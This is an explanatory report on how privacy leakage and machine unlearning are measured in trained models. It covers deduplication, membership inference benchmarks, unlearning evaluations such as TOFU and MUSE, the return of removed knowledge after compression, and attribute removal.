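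Deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data, is hard to compare across datasets because its benefit probably depends on how often documents are repeated. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times and found that the average effect on the model grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their attack found 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. The figures for two or more copies each rest on only about 100 pairs, and the experiment added copies instead of removing them. Still, the results suggest that deduplication would greatly reduce leakage for repeated documents, although it would do nothing for a sensitive document that occurs once.

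Utility measurements can also be distorted if the held-out text contains copies of training passages. A model that has memorised those passages gets a lower perplexity, which makes deduplication seem to reduce utility. Evaluators should remove the copies from the held-out text. They should also say whether the models trained with and without deduplication processed the same amount of text, because the deduplicated dataset is smaller.

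A loss-based defence changes the score that training minimises. The goldfish loss, for example, ignores a fixed selection of tokens, such as one in four, so the model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage. If the model has memorised the rest of a 50-token passage perfectly and guesses each of the 12 ignored tokens correctly 60% of the time, it would reproduce the whole passage with a probability of 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. Protection would look near-perfect in a verbatim test, though the output might differ from the original by only a few words. The other 38 tokens could still reveal that the passage was in the training data. Evaluators should also test this defence with approximate matching and a membership attack.

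### Benchmarks and conflicting results

Chen and colleagues attribute many conflicting results about membership attacks to differences in experimental set-up and metrics. Their benchmark starts from one reference model and changes the data, network, training method or later processing one at a time. This shows which change affected the leakage. They also cite evidence that attacks with similar overall success often identify different records, so they may put different people at risk.

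Results can be inconsistent even on a common benchmark. The paper reports LiRA's accuracy against its CIFAR-10 model as 56.19% in one table and 59.19% in another. With DP-SGD, LiRA scored 54.17% in attack mode but only 50.03% in audit mode, even though knowing the true members in audit mode should have given it the best threshold. Differences of a few points are therefore not a reliable basis for a ranking.

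Zhou and colleagues' survey of model inversion groups attacks by what the attacker can see, what they already know and what they try to recover. For each defence, it gives the utility loss reported in the original paper. These figures show the range of published losses, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the papers used different data, networks and attacks.

### What a comparable result must state

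Others can compare a result with their own only if the paper states at least the following:

- The dataset and its version, the number of classes, the number of training examples per class, and any label errors or duplicates the researchers know of.
- How they chose members and non-members. For text they collected after training, this includes the score of a classifier that never queries the model.
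- The network, the number of passes over the data, any pretraining data and its overlap with the private task, and which weights they trained on private data.
- Task performance for the defended model and the undefended baseline, on training and held-out data, with the chance level and the variation between runs.
- Leakage for both models under the same attacks, with the chance level. For membership inference, this means the true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate, the number of non-members and shadow models, and the result for the most exposed records or suitable canaries.
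- The attacker's access and prior knowledge, and how the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.
- For model inversion, the number of people, the data behind the image generator, and the evaluation model or judge.
- For extraction, the lengths of the prompt and continuation, the number of attempts, and how close a match has to be.
- The defence's strength and how they chose it. With differential privacy, this means ε, δ, the unit of protection and whether ε covers tuning.

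## How is the cost measured when information is removed after training?

When a patient withdraws consent or a publisher objects to the use of its articles, a developer may need to remove that data's influence from a trained model, a process called machine unlearning. To assess leakage, evaluators compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. The undefended model is not a suitable reference because it learned from the data being removed.

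Retraining a model without the data to be removed eliminates that data's influence completely but is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Another exact method reduces retraining by splitting the data into parts, training a model on each and combining their predictions, so that a removal request requires retraining only one model. But each model is trained on less data, which can lower accuracy, and requests spread over many parts can require nearly as much computation as full retraining. Most methods therefore approximate retraining by adjusting the trained model's weights.

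### The retrained model as the reference

An evaluation of unlearning needs four measurements:

- The residual trace is any remaining difference between the unlearned and retrained models on the removed data. Evaluators measure it with accuracy or an attack.
- Performance on the retained data shows whether the removal damaged what the model should still know.
- Performance on new data is the model's utility.
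- Computation matters because a method that costs as much as retraining has no purpose.

Zero accuracy on the removed data can reveal which data was removed, so it is not necessarily a sign of success. Suppose a model correctly labels 99 of 100 training pictures and 60 of 100 similar pictures it never saw. If the developer retrained it without the first 100, it would label about 60 of them correctly, but an unlearning method reduces that number to zero. An attacker who guesses "removed" after every wrong answer then identifies all 100 removed pictures and wrongly flags 40 of the others, an advantage of 60 percentage points. Before the removal, guessing "member" after every right answer gave an advantage of only 39 points.

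*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models retrained without the removed pictures still labelled 59.5% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and 35.75% on CIFAR-100. Zero accuracy on the removed pictures is the right target only in special cases, such as removing every picture of one person from a face-recognition model, since the retrained model would have no class for that person.

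### Variation between runs

Since training runs vary, the retrained reference is a range of behaviour. Unlearned models usually vary more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model. Many papers repeat only the unlearning step, always starting from the same trained model. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

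variance = (variance from training + variance from unlearning / J) / I

UNSIR damages the model's knowledge of a class and then repairs the rest. The variance of its accuracy on the removed class averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model. Ten unlearning runs from one trained model would give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten trained models would give 2.5, because extra unlearning runs don't reduce the variance between trained models.

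*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) found even larger variation when removing a random 0.1% of a set of celebrity photographs. With one method, accuracy on the removed photographs averaged 49 percentage points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten seeds. The full collection has 17,534 photographs, so each removed set had at most 18, and a single photograph could shift the accuracy by more than five points.

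They also removed all the photographs of one person at a time. After UNSIR, a ResNet-18 still scored 89 points higher than the retrained model at recognising new pictures of the removed person. Yet for every method, the membership attack's score was within 0.05 of its score on the retrained model, so UNSIR would have seemed to work if judged by that attack alone.

### Why population-wide tests give false comfort

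Most papers on unlearning test privacy with an attack that applies one decision rule to all records. Hayes and colleagues compared the best attack of this kind with U-LiRA, a version of LiRA adapted to unlearning. For each record, U-LiRA compares the outputs of models that were trained on it and then unlearned it with those of models never trained on it.

The experiment used 256 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each one unlearned 40 different sets of 200 pictures from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models, half used as shadow models and half as targets. Before unlearning, the population-wide attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, Scrub and ℓ1 Sparse, the population-wide attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA beat guessing by a margin two to three times as large. The two attacks ranked the methods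 similarly, so the population-wide attack may be adequate for choosing between methods, but it overstates how much protection the chosen method gives.

Records lose their influence at different speeds during unlearning, but unlearning methods usually stop when the average removed record looks like data the model was not trained on. At that point, some removed records still look like training data and others have an abnormally high loss, so both can be identified. Hayes and colleagues observed this in a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. An attack to identify removed records was least successful after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass it was as successful as before unlearning began.

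They also tried stopping unlearning on each string once its loss reached the level typical of models that had never seen it. Its loss often kept rising anyway because unlearning the other strings affected it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

### Separating privacy from complete removal

Naderloui and colleagues argue that U-LiRA mixes two questions. One is whether an outsider with the unlearned model can tell a removed record from one that was never used. The other is whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. The answers can differ because unlearning also changes the model's outputs on records it never saw. Their framework, RULI, therefore uses two likelihood ratios for each record:

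privacy ratio = p(output | record used, then removed) / p(output | record never used, other records removed)

removal ratio = p(output | record used, then removed) / p(output | record never used, nothing removed)

RULI estimates these probabilities from 90 shadow models. It also focuses on vulnerable pictures, which LiRA had found to be strongly memorised. The table gives the privacy attack's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate. In the last column, the developer removes both vulnerable and well-protected pictures, but the attack targets only the vulnerable ones.

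| Unlearning method | Random pictures (%) | Vulnerable pictures alone (%) | Vulnerable among protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 Sparse | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Scrub | 3 | 5 | 8.5 |
| GA+ | 7 | 6 | 22.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 4 | 21 | 18.5 |

ℓ1 Sparse deletes small weights and then trains on the retained data. Scrub pushes the model's predictions on removed pictures away from the original ones. GA+ raises the loss on the removed data and afterwards trains on the retained data, while NegGrad+ does both at once. The figures come from single runs with a few hundred target pictures, so small differences mean little.

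In a comparison averaged over ten runs, U-LiRA found 1.1% of the pictures removed by Scrub when it targeted random ones from a single class, and 8.6% when it targeted vulnerable ones. Switching to RULI's privacy ratio raised the rate to 11.8%, so most of the increase came from the choice of pictures.

The two ratios were very different for ℓ1 Sparse. The privacy attack was right 54.4% of the time, but the removal test correctly distinguished the unlearned model's outputs from a retrained model's 81.1% of the time. An outsider would learn little about which vulnerable pictures had been removed, even though the method had not reproduced the effect of retraining.

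The choice of attack also affects which method looks closest to retraining. Chen and colleagues compared two other methods, SalUn and SFR-on. Under the strongest attacks, SFR-on was generally closer to retraining when they removed a random 5% or 10% of the data, and SalUn was closer when they removed 50%. However, some attacks reversed the order.

### Harm to the people who stay

Removing one person's record from a trained model can expose other people's. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, NegGrad+ made the U-LiRA attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images they examined. Many unlearning methods train further on the retained data to preserve accuracy, which can strengthen the model's memory of those records. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that LiRA and two other attacks did slightly better on retained records after unlearning. An attack that used the model's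 confidence before and after unlearning did much better, so an attacker who saved the old version has an additional advantage.

Retained records can lose accuracy as well. Naderloui and colleagues measured it separately for vulnerable pictures that should have stayed in the CIFAR-10 model:

| Model | New pictures (%) | All retained pictures (%) | Vulnerable retained pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
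| Retrained | 90.7 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| ℓ1 Sparse | 88.4 | 94.8 | 45.1 |
| Scrub | 89.6 | 97.6 | 70.1 |
| GA+ | 84.2 | 94.4 | 62.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.7 | 96.9 | 81.0 |

ℓ1 Sparse leaked least in the privacy test, and its accuracy on new pictures was only 2.3 points below the retrained model's. On the vulnerable retained pictures it was 51 points below. Part of its apparent privacy probably comes from forgetting unusual records in general, including those that nobody asked to remove.

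### TOFU and MUSE

Two benchmarks from 2024 established the usual measurements for language models. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on this text. The task is to remove what a model learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data, and training a reference model without them takes little compute.

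TOFU's main measure of removal starts with a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

The calculation adjusts the probabilities for answer length. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and reference models, and its p-value is the "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means that the two models clearly differ, and a high value means that the test found no clear difference.

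Forget quality is not comparable between tasks of different sizes, because it is a p-value, which depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. Suppose the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.2. With the 40 questions of the 1% task, the p-value is about 0.4, which would count as good forgetting. With the 400 questions of the 10% task, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002.

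TOFU measures answer probability, word overlap with the correct answer and a rescaled truth ratio, each on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Its utility score is the harmonic mean of the nine results. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the score is 0.45, although the ordinary average is 0.72.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% task. On the larger tasks, the models with high forget quality were no longer usable, and some repeated one word repeatedly. In one test, performance fell most on the retained authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts, so a utility test limited to distant topics would have missed most of the drop.

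Later methods did much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task with almost no loss of utility, although this score comes from the point in training where forget quality was highest. TOFU was still widely used in November 2026, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested its method on the 1% and 5% tasks.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Their six criteria are that the model should not reproduce the removed text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data, and that it should keep its utility, cope with large removals and handle repeated requests. These are some of the results for news:

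| Model | Verbatim score | Knowledge score | Membership difference (%) | Knowledge of retained news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO, trained on retained news | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO, kept close to the original | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The first two scores measure how much the model's output overlaps in wording with the removed text and with answers about it. The retrained model scores well above zero on both, because some continuations and answers can be guessed. The membership difference is the relative difference between an attack's AUC on a given model and on the retrained one. A large negative value means the removed text still looks like training data, and a large positive value means the model's loss on that text has become abnormally high.

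Gradient ascent raises the loss on the removed text. It had the best membership result of the three methods, but its model couldn't answer questions about the retained news either. NPO also lowers the probability of the removed text, but limits how far the model moves from the original. When combined with training on retained news, it almost stopped verbatim copying, but the model could still answer many questions about the removed articles. Utility also fell as Lee and colleagues removed more text or made successive removal requests.

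### Does removed knowledge return?

After unlearning, a model may still contain knowledge that no longer appears in its answers. To check for this, evaluators train the model a little more or compress it, then test whether the knowledge returns. If they use further training, they need to compare the result with that of a model that never saw the removed data, because that model also learns from the new examples. If the same training raises that model's score on the removed facts from 10% to 30% and the unlearned model's from 10% to 70%, the larger gain suggests that the unlearned model still contained some of the knowledge.

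Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used such checks to test the measurements themselves. They trained 30 models with the facts in question and 30 without, and calculated how well each measurement separated the two groups. They then took about 400 unlearned models and checked whether a good result survived compression and further training. In the table, 1 is the best possible score:

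| Measurement | Separates the two groups | Survives compression | Survives further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership attack using the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest. The membership attack detects the facts well in ordinary models, but a reassuring result often does not hold after compression. The ranking may not hold for other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) found that BLEU, a measure of word overlap, had the best combined score for models that accept both pictures and text.

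Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods by combining scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The retrained reference model scored only 0.58 out of 1, slightly above the best method's 0.53, because the forgetting score keeps rising even when a model forgets more than the reference does. They warn that other ways of combining the scores can produce very different rankings.

Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that unlearning often changes weights by less than the rounding step. If the step is 0.1 and weights are rounded down, a change from 0.53 to 0.56 disappears, since both become 0.5. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that, on MUSE's news task, unlearned models kept an average of about 13% of the original model's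 knowledge before compression to 4 bits per weight, and about 54% afterwards.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on a model with eight billion weights, and none combined strong forgetting, high utility and resistance to 4-bit compression. But removal with the method in *KUDA* (2026) largely survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some utility. A developer who plans to release a compressed model should therefore measure both forgetting and utility on the compressed version.

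Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for hidden knowledge in 398 unlearned models from the TOFU 10% task. For questions that a model no longer answered correctly, they checked whether its middle layers still pointed towards the missing name. On a scale where the reference model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, the median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the reference. Scores depended heavily on the unlearning method, and the median for NPO was 0.

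Models with higher scores recovered the removed knowledge in fewer steps of further training (a rank correlation of −0.70). The scores correlated more weakly with how much knowledge the models recovered, at 0.35 overall and only 0.18 among models that had passed the ordinary forgetting test. They were almost useless for predicting which facts would return, so they can't be used to certify that a particular person's data are gone.

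### Removing an attribute

A developer may want to remove an attribute, such as gender, from a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each input. The model should still perform its main task, such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography, so the loss of utility is the fall in accuracy on that task. To measure how much information about the attribute remains, the evaluator trains a new classifier to recover it from the altered representations and compares the classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value.

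The classifier used to test whether an attribute has been removed must be a new one, trained after the removal. A common way to remove an attribute is to train the model against an adversary, which is a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the model's representations. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) applied this method to attributes of people who had written tweets. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better than chance. The training had stopped one classifier from predicting the attributes, but much of the information was still present.

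*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, replaces the opponent with a formula. The formula makes the smallest change to the representations that gives them the same average for every value of the attribute. The paper proves that when these averages are equal, no linear classifier (one that only adds up weighted inputs) can predict the attribute with a lower expected cross-entropy than a classifier that ignores the representation.

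The guarantee does not cover non-linear classifiers. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each 1 or −1, which are equal for women and opposite for men, and that the two possible pairs within each group are equally common. The average is (0, 0) for both groups, so the condition holds, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. An evaluator should therefore also try non-linear classifiers. In an invented example, 55% of the people are women, and removal lowers task accuracy from 80% to 78%. A new linear classifier identifies gender correctly 55% of the time, no better than always guessing "woman", while a small neural network is correct 75% of the time. Reporting only the linear result would make it seem that gender had been completely removed with a two-point loss in task accuracy, when the removal was only partial.

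Song and colleagues found a similar problem in language models when they trained against their own test for hidden knowledge. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, which looked like an improvement, but the share of removed facts that returned after further training rose from 28% to 39%, and utility fell from 0.53 to 0.47. A test used to guide the removal can't provide independent evidence that the removal worked.
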